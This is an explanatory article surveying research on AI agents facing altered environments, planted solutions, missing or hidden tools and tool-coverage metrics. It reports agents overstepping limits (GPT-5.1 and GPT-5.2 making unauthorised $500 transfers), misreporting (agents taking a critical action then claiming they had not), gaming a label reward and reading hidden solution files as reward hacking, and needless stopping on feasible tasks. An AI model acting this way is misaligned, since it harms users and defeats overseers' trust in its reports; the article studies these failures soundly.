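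The filter is a bigger concern. It removes every altered task that GPT-5.5 failed in all eight attempts, including any that another model could have solved. This favours GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 still had a larger gap on Endless Terminals than Kimi-2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The filter also removes the hardest changes, so the gaps understate how much damage a solvable change can do.

GPT-5.5 also labelled the steps in its own trajectories. Small differences between models at any step therefore mean little, but a 23-point difference in diagnosis is harder to explain by lenient labelling. GPT-5.5's final score, which comes from automatic tests, is also far higher than Grok-4.20's.

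### Resemblance to a first deployment

An agent working on an altered task has never seen the original. It starts with an empty context, so it sees no change, and the assumption that fails comes from its training. The same is true of an agent in its first deployment.

Changes in the middle of a task are a different problem because they make the agent's own observations out of date. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 tasks, such as one in which ticket prices shift after the agent has chosen the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35.39% of attempts in May 2026. The common errors were acting on the old state, misdiagnosing the change and failing to check the result after adapting. These are much like the failures on AGNI's tasks, so agents seem to have trouble giving up a wrong belief whether it came from training or from an earlier step.

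AGNI also differs from a real first deployment in other ways. It breaks one assumption in an otherwise ordinary Linux system, while unfamiliar business software may differ from what an agent expects in many places, mostly harmlessly. AGNI also keeps only changes that make the reference solution fail, so its gaps measure how much a harmful surprise hurts performance, but not how often such surprises occur.

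Some of the changes look more like sabotage than ordinary variation. In one task, a script replaces `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background, and won't start the server that the task requires. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the 345 changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausible they were in practice, but it had also invented the changes.

Diagnosis may also be easier in a terminal than with a fixed set of tools, because the agent can open configuration files, inspect raw bytes and run small tests. The booking agent has ten tools, none of which shows how the system interprets `duration`, so it can infer the unit only by comparing bookings. AGNI's results may therefore be optimistic for deployments of this kind.

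### Training on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a small model, Qwen3-8B, to adapt. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success rate on the original evaluation tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its success rate on the altered ones rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. The gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

When the researchers trained the model on 4,000 ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same 4,000, it solved 59.8% of the original evaluation tasks and 29.5% of the altered ones. Success on altered tasks was more than two and a half times as high for the same number of training tasks, and success on ordinary tasks did not fall. The evaluation tasks were new to the model, but the same pipeline altered both the training and evaluation tasks, so the model may partly have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On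 altered tasks from TB-Lite, a source it had not trained on, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Having the model label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, in both training and use, further raised the share of altered Endless Terminals tasks it solved, to 37.9%. Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. One version of the reward gave credit for new fixes after a failure if the model had labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The model then followed 88.2% of failures with such a label, up from 31.5%, but it solved only 25.1% of the altered tasks, and its share of failed commands more than doubled. It had apparently learned to use the labels without getting better at diagnosis.

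A different training method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. Using only ordinary tasks, it did nearly as well on altered tasks as training on the altered tasks themselves. After ECHO training, Qwen3-8B solved 26.3% of the altered tasks and 68.7% of the originals. Learning to predict ordinary responses may help an agent notice unusual ones, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

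### Planted solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how agents respond to unexpected help, whereas AGNI tests how they respond to an unexpected obstacle. In April 2026, they placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks, a method they call solution injection. On Terminal-Bench and on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in public code, the solution was a file named `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

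The researchers wanted to measure environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. They used two measures. Discovery@*k* is the probability that the solution's file name or documentation appears in the agent's context in at least one of *k* attempts. Interaction@*k* is the probability that the agent opens, runs or calls the solution in at least one of *k* attempts. If the event occurs in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

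1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The score is the average over all tasks. If an agent opens the solution in 2 of 10 attempts at a task, the estimate is 20% for *k* = 1 and 78% for *k* = 5.

The table gives both measures for single attempts, with discovery first.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
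|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100.0% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The agents usually came across the solution but rarely looked at it outside Terminal-Bench. They could use it, however. When the instructions told GPT-OSS-120B to find and run the file, it did so in 95.0% of Terminal-Bench attempts, and its success rate rose from 55.9% to 81.7%. Its behaviour also varied between attempts. Interaction@10 on Terminal-Bench was 82.5%, so on most tasks at least one of ten attempts used the file.

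Several conditions changed how often agents used the solutions:

- **Extra tools.** Adding a file-editing tool to the command line lowered GPT-OSS-120B's interaction rate on SWE-Bench from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The researchers suspect that agents go straight to a familiar editing routine when they have a tool for it.
- **Reasoning effort.** On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B's interaction rate rose from 11.1% at low effort to 37.1% at high effort. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every level.
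- **Instructions.** Telling the agent to investigate every file it discovered raised the rate on Terminal-Bench from 23.1% to 37.1%. It also raised success on the unmodified benchmark from 40.0% to 44.5%.
- **Narrow training.** Command A Reasoning solved 44.2% of the AppWorld tasks in one attempt after training on AppWorld, and 34.5% after training on more varied terminal tasks. But the AppWorld-trained version used the solution at least once in ten attempts on only 26.9% of tasks, against 41.5% for the other.

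Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that most increase curiosity also give the best results on the unmodified benchmarks. This held for the instructions they tried but not for the editing tool, which raised success on the unmodified tasks while lowering interaction. In an ordinary environment, a good routine can help more than attention to stray files. Training on a specific domain did not always reduce curiosity. On SWE-Bench, the version of Command A Reasoning trained on similar coding tasks had a higher interaction rate (21.5%) than the version trained on terminal tasks (14.8%).

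### Whether an agent should use a planted answer

Other researchers would count the same behaviour as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) treats any reading of a hidden solution file as a reward hack, meaning that the agent passes the test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, applied a similar rule in an audit of 500 successful runs on command-line tasks and flagged 24, eight of them because the agent had read the expected answer in the task's own scripts. So an agent that ignores `solution.sh` might be behaving properly.

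Most newer models tested do respond to requests for such restraint. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the solution and tests for each task in a folder labelled as validation material. Without further instructions, five models opened these files in 22.7% to 47.7% of runs in August 2026. A general warning to avoid unintended ways of solving the task cut the rate roughly in half for four of the models, for example from 30.7% to 17.4% for Claude Opus 5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%.

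There is little evidence that scruples kept agents in the April experiment from using the solutions they found. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of agents that had seen a solution but not used it. The model found no cases where an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 4.9% of cases an agent said it preferred its own approach. Most often, the agents did not mention the solution at all. This evidence is limited because the model saw only the three turns after each discovery, and agents may not write down every reason for what they do.

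A test with another file name is stronger evidence that honesty doesn't explain why the agent leaves the solution unopened. When the researchers put the solution in a file called `README.md`, GPT-OSS-120B opened it in 37.5% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, almost the same rate as for `solution.sh`. The name `README.md` doesn't reveal that the file contains a solution, so the agent had no reason to avoid it as cheating. The instructions on this benchmark also told the agent to examine every file it discovered, so it disobeyed them when it left the file unopened.

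The objection is stronger on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, the instructions set out a procedure of finding the relevant code, reproducing the error and editing the source, and an agent could follow it faithfully without touching a stray script. On AppWorld, the instructions were to complete everyday tasks through the apps' interfaces, and a command that reveals the answer looks like something the testers left behind. The very low rates there are therefore weak evidence of a lack of curiosity.

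AGNI largely avoids this ambiguity, because working out why a log search returns zero is part of the task and the pipeline rejects tasks on which GPT-5.5 tried to cheat. So AGNI's results are better evidence that agents fail to revise their plans than those from solution injection, which mainly show how much agents can see without responding to it.

### A stricter definition of curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers use the word "curiosity" too loosely. In this position paper from November 2026, they draw on older work in reinforcement learning, in which a curious agent seeks out experiences that improve its predictions. They propose that an agent should meet four conditions:

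1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the current episode.
3. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

An agent in an open-ended setting must also choose what to investigate. By this standard, an agent would not count as curious just because it opened `solution.sh`. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents vary their actions and inputs while their predictive model stays fixed.

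One reply is that a model with fixed weights can still learn within its context, since its predictions change as observations accumulate. The researchers accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions but not the last two. An agent may need only the first two for a single task. In the successful runs on AGNI's altered tasks, models with fixed weights diagnosed an unexpected condition and changed their approach.

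The paper also cites the solution-injection results as evidence that agents do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. Those experiments recorded whether agents opened a file or called a command but did not measure predictions, so they cannot settle the question. Amayuelas and colleagues propose more direct tests. For the second condition, researchers would check whether an agent that received a set of observations predicts new responses better than a control agent that did not. For the third, they would offer actions of similar value to the task and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one.

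The fourth condition matters most for cold-start failures. The test first clears the agent's context but keeps whatever the system has stored, then clears the store as well. Suppose the booking agent has worked out that a `duration` of 4 means one hour. If it still predicts this correctly after the first reset but not after the second, the stored record preserved the lesson. If it fails after the first reset, it will have to work out what `duration` means again on its next task.

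## Missing tools and tools the agent does not find

An agent can check every assumption and still fail because it has no working tool for the job. Suppose again that a user of the booking system wants to invite Maria Lopez, and that `create_booking` accepts attendees only by employee number. The agent may be unable to get her number for any of three reasons:

- **Missing tool.** The server does not offer `find_employee`, and no other tool shows employee numbers.
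- **Broken tool.** The server offers `find_employee`, but it returns an empty list for every name.
- **Unfound tool.** `find_employee` works, but the harness shows the agent only a few tools and leaves it to search for the rest. The agent searches for "send invitation", and `find_employee` is not among the results.

If the tool is missing, the agent should report this before it changes anything, so that the user can decide whether to book the room without the invitation. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) likewise requires an agent facing an infeasible task to abstain and name the obstacle. Feasibility depends on the task and the environment, so an agent that attempts a feasible task and fails was still right to attempt it.

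If the tool is broken, the agent should look for a substitute and stop only if there is none. If `find_employee` is broken, for example, it could take Lopez's number from an old meeting. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests both responses. In some tasks a tool is broken but a replacement exists under another name. In others the benchmark removes a critical tool, and the agent should refuse.

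Broken tools are hard to recognise when they return no error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection, confirmed that 7 of 15 tools failed in more than half of their test cases. The auditors searched for cases likely to fail, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Most of the faults were in the underlying APIs or in the wrapper code that connects them to the agent.

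If a tool exists but the agent has not found it, the agent should search again in different words instead of stopping. But the agent cannot tell from a failed search whether the tool is missing or the search missed it. Failing to find a tool can be a cold-start failure, because an agent that has used `find_employee` before can request it by name.

### Asking models whether their tools suffice

*Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of missing tools. The researchers took requests from two benchmarks, API-Bank and ToolBench, and replaced the tools each request needed with similar ones that could not do the job. They checked by hand that no remaining tool could fulfill the request. Models then answered yes or no to whether the tools were sufficient, in both altered and unaltered cases. On API-Bank, GPT-4o-mini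 was right 88.8% of the time and GPT-4 87.9%, while people scored 81.1% on a smaller sample. On ToolBench, which uses real-world APIs, the best model scored 77.7%.

Asking GPT-4 about missing tools seems to have helped it recognise them. When the researchers instead let it continue the conversation and recorded whether it called a tool, its accuracy on API-Bank fell to 80.5%. If altered and unaltered cases were about equally common, the published scores imply that GPT-4 recognised more than 80% of the missing tools when asked but only about two thirds when not asked.

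Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, introduced a tool-awareness score. They withheld a necessary tool in 575 tasks and asked each model whether it had the right tools. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), and the score is

tool awareness = (number of "no" answers + number of "idk" answers) ÷ number of tasks

In 314 of the tasks, the missing tool did work that a person could not easily do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85% on these and GPT-4o scored 9%. Claude also answered "yes" in 94% of the tasks where no tool was missing, so it was not answering "no" indiscriminately. In the other 261 tasks, the missing tool did something simple, such as telling a joke. A model can do that without a tool, so "yes" may be a reasonable answer, and the score on these tasks is a weaker measure of whether a model notices missing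 tools.

Recognising a missing tool did not usually lead Claude to seek help. When the models could consult a person, Claude did so in only 27% of the 314 harder tasks. Pass rates across all 575 tasks stayed at 25% for Claude and 28% for GPT-4o.

### How FeasiGen makes a task infeasible

Both studies relied on people to choose the tools to remove or to check the result. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, introduced an automatic method called FeasiGen in May 2026. It turns a feasible task into an infeasible one in four steps:

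1. FeasiGen takes a task from an existing benchmark, with a fixed set of tools *T*.
2. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the task. For each successful run *j*, FeasiGen records *S*<sub>*j*</sub>, the set of tools that the run used.
3. FeasiGen finds the tools that all the successful runs have in common: *C* = *S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>3</sub>.
4. FeasiGen removes these tools, leaving *T*′ = *T* \ *C*. The user's request stays the same.

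If one run succeeds without a tool, the task does not need that tool, and the intersection excludes it. If three different models all use the same tool, the task probably does need it, but all three may have overlooked another way to do the task. A task with several solutions may also have no tool common to every solution.

Suppose that a user asks the booking agent for Maria Lopez's employee number. One model calls `find_employee`. Another calls `list_bookings` to find an old meeting and `get_booking` to read the attendees' numbers. The two sets of tools are

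*S*<sub>1</sub> = {`find_employee`}

*S*<sub>2</sub> = {`list_bookings`, `get_booking`}

The two routes share no tool, so the intersection is empty whatever the third model does. FeasiGen therefore has nothing to remove and cannot make an infeasible version of the task. Removing `find_employee` and `get_booking` together would have blocked both routes, but neither tool is in the intersection. Making a task infeasible requires removing at least one tool from every working route. FeasiGen can do this only when the routes share a tool, so its benchmark leaves out many tasks that have independent solutions.

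Suppose all three models call `find_employee`. FeasiGen removes that tool and labels the task infeasible, even though an agent can still find the number in an old meeting. If a tested agent does so, the benchmark counts its success as an error.

A human check suggests that such mislabelled tasks are uncommon. FeasiGen produced 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 original ones: 445 from BFCL, 300 from StableToolBench, 184 from API-Bank and 107 from tau-bench. Two annotators examined a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 were infeasible (94.7%, 95% confidence interval 91.4% to 96.8%). In 8 of the 15 mislabelled tasks, a remaining tool could do the same work as the removed one. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two others, the user's request already contained the information the removed tool would have supplied.

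The human check is important because some of the runs counted as successful may not have been. The researchers say they kept only tasks that all three models completed, and 107 tau-bench tasks passed this filter. Yet in their later evaluation, GPT-5.5 solved 19.4% of the 165 original tau-bench tasks, or about 32. The runs used to build the benchmark presumably had a looser standard of success.

### False continue rates

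Cheng and colleagues tested nine models on the infeasible tasks. The instructions told each model to assess first whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to answer "STOP" and name what was missing. The main measure is

false continue rate = infeasible tasks on which the agent does not stop ÷ all infeasible tasks

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the share of infeasible tasks on which a model continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. On tau-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of the infeasible tasks. Models that solved more of the original tasks did not reliably stop more often on the infeasible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved the most original tasks (59.6%) but continued on 54.6% of the infeasible ones. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

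The rates were much lower when the researchers split the work between two models. A planner broke the task into steps and identified the capabilities it needed, and then an executor made the tool calls. The table compares four models acting alone with the same models acting as planners.

| Model | False continue rate alone | As planner for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
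| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The paper's headline result is a drop from 54.6% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro works alone to 17.5% when it carries out GPT-5.5's plans. GPT-5.5's own rate was 23.5%, so much of the drop may come from adding a model that was already better at stopping. The table avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself across the two roles.

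Having two models that can each stop the run does not fully explain why pairs continued less often. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 24.3%. If their decisions were independent, both would continue on about 14%. With Qwen as planner, the actual rate was 2.6%, so Qwen behaved differently in that role. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner notices a missing tool earlier because it must list the required capabilities before any tool call.

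### Needless stopping

Another possibility is that Qwen stopped more often as a planner whether or not the task was feasible. An agent that always stops is useless but has a false continue rate of zero. On tau-bench, Qwen's false continue rate fell from 86.0% alone to 0.0% as planner for GPT-5.5, which could result from either careful checking or indiscriminate stopping. The researchers ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, and they would have needed feasible ones too to rule out indiscriminate stopping.

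Cheng and colleagues do not report how often each model stopped needlessly. They report a combined score, the share of all tasks on which the agent either stopped correctly or completed a feasible task. Needless stops and failed attempts both count as failures, so the score does not distinguish them. The score can also favor an agent that stops too often. The tau-bench set has 165 feasible and 107 infeasible tasks, so an agent that always stopped would score 39.3% (107 of 272). The best of the nine models, GPT-5.5, scored 37.1%.

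Some models appear to have stopped needlessly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had the two lowest false continue rates and also solved the fewest feasible tasks, 51.1% and 50.1%. The other seven models solved between 56.5% and 59.6%. A general readiness to stop would produce this pattern, but the two GPT models may instead have been weaker at the tasks.

The instruction to stop makes these rates a poor guide to ordinary use. Most users do not tell an agent to check its tools and answer "STOP". Agents without that instruction would probably continue more often, as suggested by GPT-4's lower accuracy in the 2024 study when nobody asked about its tools. However, the instructions also barred the models from using their own knowledge in place of a missing tool, whereas an ordinary user who asks for the meaning of a word would not object if the agent answered without a dictionary.

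It is unclear how often continuing did harm. The researchers examined 100 runs they had classed as correct despite the missing tools, and in 91 the model had answered directly without using the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. The paper also lists how many infeasible tasks each model "correctly completed". For all nine models on all four benchmarks, this equals the number of tasks on which the model continued, so the list does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

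Some of the runs counted as continuing may have been awkwardly worded refusals. The largest Qwen model had a higher false continue rate with reasoning (44.7%) than without it (40.0%). With reasoning, it tended to suggest outside services the user could try, while without reasoning it said briefly it had no suitable tool. A user might find both answers acceptable.

### Pairing feasible and infeasible tasks

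*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that directly addresses needless stopping. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one version and decline the other, and the versions differ in a single detail, such as one tool. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that decides at random cannot exceed 25%.

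To decline correctly, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification without making the critical change. A program checks the tool calls, and GPT-5.4 judges the final message. Two of the benchmark's eight scenarios concern tools. In one, the agent can see before it starts that the available tools are insufficient. In the other, a tool fails during the task.

The table gives results for five of the 17 models. The "stopped" columns include only the pairs in which the model completed the feasible version.

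| Model | Insufficient tools: paired accuracy | Insufficient tools: stopped | Tool failure: paired accuracy | Tool failure: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 66.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.1% | 81.7% | 67.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 57.2% | 41.1% | 46.4% |

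Insufficient tools was the easiest of the eight scenarios, with an average paired accuracy of 67% across all models, compared with 45.7% across all scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect when a tool was missing but much less reliable when one failed during the task. Each scenario has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each pair once, so differences of a few points mean little.

The paired design also reveals failures on feasible tasks, which can result from too much caution. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in every insufficient-tools pair whose feasible version it had completed, but it failed the feasible version in a fifth of the pairs. Some of these failures may have been needless stops and others ordinary mistakes. FeasiGen's false continue rate would have recorded the perfect stopping but not these failures.

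In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have declined, it took no critical action but did not tell the user it had stopped. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because a user who hears nothing cannot supply the missing tool. In another 2.6%, the agent took the critical action and then claimed it had not. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised transfer of $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing.

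Agents can also give up on tools that would soon work again. In *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark with simulated errors, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 often abandoned a task after a temporary error and explained why it could not continue.

### Why agents do not find tools

FeasiGen works only when the agent has a fixed set of tools. If the agent can search for more, it may find a substitute for a tool the researchers removed. Many deployed agents have to search because their harness does not show them every tool at the start. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several examples. Claude Code loads only a core subset of its 43 tools and offers a keyword search for the others. By default, Codex makes the tools of connected MCP servers available only through a ranked text search. Hermes switches to search when the descriptions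 from MCP servers and plug-ins would fill more than 10% of the context.

The main reason for hiding tools is that their descriptions use many tokens. In ComplexMCP, the descriptions of just over 300 tools take up about 30,000 tokens in every call to the model, so a task with eleven rounds of tool calls uses about 360,000 tokens on descriptions alone. Providers charge less for repeated text, but the model still has to process it.

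*SING* (2026) separates three errors that can occur when an agent has to search for tools: the agent may never look for the right kind of tool, the search may return nothing suitable, or the agent may find the right tool and misuse it. In an example of the first error, the task was to take the month and day on which the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died and find the phase of the moon on that date in the year the book came out. The agent searched for tools that give historical moon phases and for a general encyclopedia, but never for a tool that could identify the author and her date of death, so even a perfect search engine could not have returned one.

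A search may return nothing suitable because a tool is poorly described or because the request is worded differently from the description. A common search method turns the request and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the closest matches. Xu and colleagues' survey of tool use describes a refinement called ToolDreamer, which generates a description of an ideal tool for the task and then searches for real tools that resemble it.

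### ComplexMCP

ComplexMCP (Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests how well agents work with many tools, both when they see the whole list and when they have to search for tools. It has 47 hand-written tasks in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, flights and other purposes. The requests do not name the tools, and the hardest tasks require more than 30 different tools.

In one experiment, researchers added irrelevant tools to the agent's list, from none to the full set of more than 300. The success rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell markedly as the list grew, while those of the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely held up.

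The researchers then gave these two models shorter lists. In one version, a search based on the user's request selected 30 or 60 tools before the agent started. In another, the agent began with only a search tool and could use it throughout the task.

| Tools available to the agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 60 tools selected at the start | 27.7% | 24.8% |
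| 30 tools selected at the start | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Tools found by searching during the task | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Every form of search did much worse than the full list. Li and colleagues attribute this to tools that a task needs but the request does not suggest. To send a message, for example, the agent may first have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. A search for "send a message" is unlikely to return a tool for network settings. With the full list, the agent can at least notice that such a tool exists.

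Tool search might lower scores less with a different setup. A selection of 30 tools is bound to fail on tasks that need more than 30, and the researchers used a small, older model to match requests to tools. Their results also suggest that experience could help. An agent that had sent messages before could remember that it needs the network tool first and search for it by name. Part of the 18-point gap between Gemini's full-list and search results may therefore be due to cold-start failures, although Li and colleagues did not test agents with such memories.

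Search becomes the bottleneck when there are thousands of tools. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (October 2026), success fell by 79.6 percentage points as the catalogue grew from 32 to 2,048 tools, when the search covered the whole catalogue at once. Adding a router that chose the connected service before the search recovered 58.1 of those points. In the experiments on finding tools, 24.5% of 4,536 runs ended before the model did anything, because the search had not returned the necessary tools. These failures are not evidence about the model, and an agent that could search again might have avoided some of them.

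In smaller catalogues, strong models find most of the tools they need. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave agents a keyword search over 511 tools and compared the tools they found with those in a reference solution. In July 2026, the three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the reference tools and used 81% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 found almost the same share, yet their success rates differed by about 15 points because of what they did with the tools. GLM-4.6V found only 70.4%, so better search would probably help it more.

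### Finding a tool and calling it correctly

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) scored agents separately on how well they find tools (routing quality) and how reliably they make valid calls (valid call rate), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents traded shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money in live markets from 13 April to 13 May 2026. In one configuration, they had to find tools for market information in a large collection.

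| Model | Routing quality | Valid call rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.805 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.736 | 0.978 |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest at finding tools, but its calls were almost always valid. Grok-4.20 was better at finding tools, but about a third of its calls were invalid. A better search tool would probably help Qwen3-Max more, while Grok-4.20 would benefit more from clearer argument schemas or a record of past successful calls.

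Neither score predicted how much money the agents made. Grok-4.20 had the lowest overall tool score of the four models tested in this configuration and the highest return. Over a single month, market movements can easily outweigh differences in tool use, so the returns are weak evidence about either ability. The valid call rate is also limited, because a valid call can still be wrong, like the booking agent's `duration` of 60.

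## What tool coverage measures

Tool coverage is the share of available tools called during a particular activity, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing the activity. If the company in the booking example reports 80% coverage, its tests may have called eight of the ten tools, or the agent may have called eight while practising before release or in its first month of working for users.

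None of these figures shows whether the ten tools are enough for the users' tasks. The measure for that is the share of tasks the ten tools are enough for, rather than a share of tools.

| Quantity | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by testing | Tools called in tests ÷ tools available | Which tools have the developers seen the agent use? |
| Coverage by practice | Tools called in practice ÷ tools available | Which tools has the agent had a chance to learn about? |
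| Coverage by use | Tools called on users' tasks ÷ tools available | Which tools does the agent use in its work? |
| Sufficiency of the tool set | Tasks whose required tools all exist ÷ all tasks | Could the agent do the work at all? |

Coverage and sufficiency can move in opposite directions, because coverage is calculated only over the tools the server offers. Suppose the server offers ten tools and the tests call all of them except `find_employee` and `report_fault`, for a coverage of 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. If the server then stops offering `find_employee`, coverage rises to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%, although the agent can no longer look up the people it should invite.

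Coverage by use can also be ambiguous. If the agent never calls `order_catering`, nobody may have wanted food, or the agent may have failed to find the tool. The company can count calls in its own trajectories, but outsiders usually cannot. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 MCP tools, could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data, and downloads record installations, not tool calls.

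Researchers use "coverage" for other quantities too. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines the "functional coverage" of 1,328,233 tool specifications, meaning what the tools offer, whether or not anyone has called them. Ye and colleagues' exploration checkpoint coverage measures how much an agent discovers, and *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) scores how many of a user's requirements a single run has covered.

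### AgentAssay's five measures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formal definition of coverage by testing. AgentAssay is a framework from March 2026 for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. Its definition is

*C*<sub>tool</sub> = |*T*<sub>used</sub>| ÷ |*T*|

where *T* is the set of tools available to the agent and *T*<sub>used</sub> is the set it called in at least one test run.

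Bhardwaj warns that one trivial call counts as much as calls with many different inputs. A test in which the booking agent makes its mistaken call with a `duration` of 60 would still cover `create_booking`. AgentAssay therefore adds four other measures:

- **Path coverage** is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls in the tests, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
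- **State coverage** is 1 − e<sup>−*n*/λ</sup>, where *n* is the number of distinct situations the tests have reached, after grouping similar ones, and λ is the number expected for that kind of agent.
- **Boundary coverage** is the share of extreme parameter values that the tests have tried, such as the shortest and longest `duration`.
- **Model coverage** is the share of the language models the developer intends to support that the tests have included.

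Path coverage needs an estimate because nobody knows how many paths an agent could take. One option is the Chao1 formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests show *d* different paths, with *f*<sub>1</sub> of them occurring once and *f*<sub>2</sub> twice, the estimated total is

*d* + *f*<sub>1</sub>² ÷ 2*f*<sub>2</sub>

For example, if testing has found 20 paths, 10 of them once and 5 of them twice, the estimated total is 30 and path coverage is 67%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 33.1 and path coverage falls to 63%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can temporarily fall as testing continues.

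State coverage depends on λ, which developers have to estimate from earlier test runs. Reaching 50 states gives a score of 63% if λ is 50, but 39% if λ is 100. Two teams can compare their scores only if they use the same λ and group situations the same way.

Boundary coverage partly addresses trivial calls, because it requires more than one value of `duration`. But a boundary value counts as tested once the agent has used it, whether or not anyone checks how long the booking lasts.

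The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures (the fifth root of their product). A zero on any measure makes the score zero, so a developer cannot compensate for an untested area with good results elsewhere. The score also depends on the developer's plans. If a company has tested the one model it uses and then decides to support four more, model coverage falls from 1 to 0.2 and the overall score falls by 28%, even though the tests have not changed.

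*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that a test suite can exercise every intended call in isolation and still miss calls in the wrong order, unsafe intermediate states and failed recovery. For instance, the booking agent might cancel a meeting before checking that another room is free, even though separate tests of `cancel_booking` and `search_rooms` would both pass.

### How many tasks eight tools cover

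A simple calculation shows why 80% tool coverage can leave most tasks partly untested. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that the tests have exercised eight of the ten booking tools and that each task needs three tools, with every set of three equally likely. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible sets, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only tested tools. The share of tasks for which the tests have exercised every required tool is therefore

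C(8, 3) ÷ C(10, 3) = 56 ÷ 120 = 47%

On the other 53% of tasks, the agent needs at least one tool that the tests never called. The share of fully covered tasks would be 80% if each task needed one tool, 62% if it needed two, and 22% if it needed five. Covering a ninth tool would raise the share for three-tool tasks from 47% to 70%.

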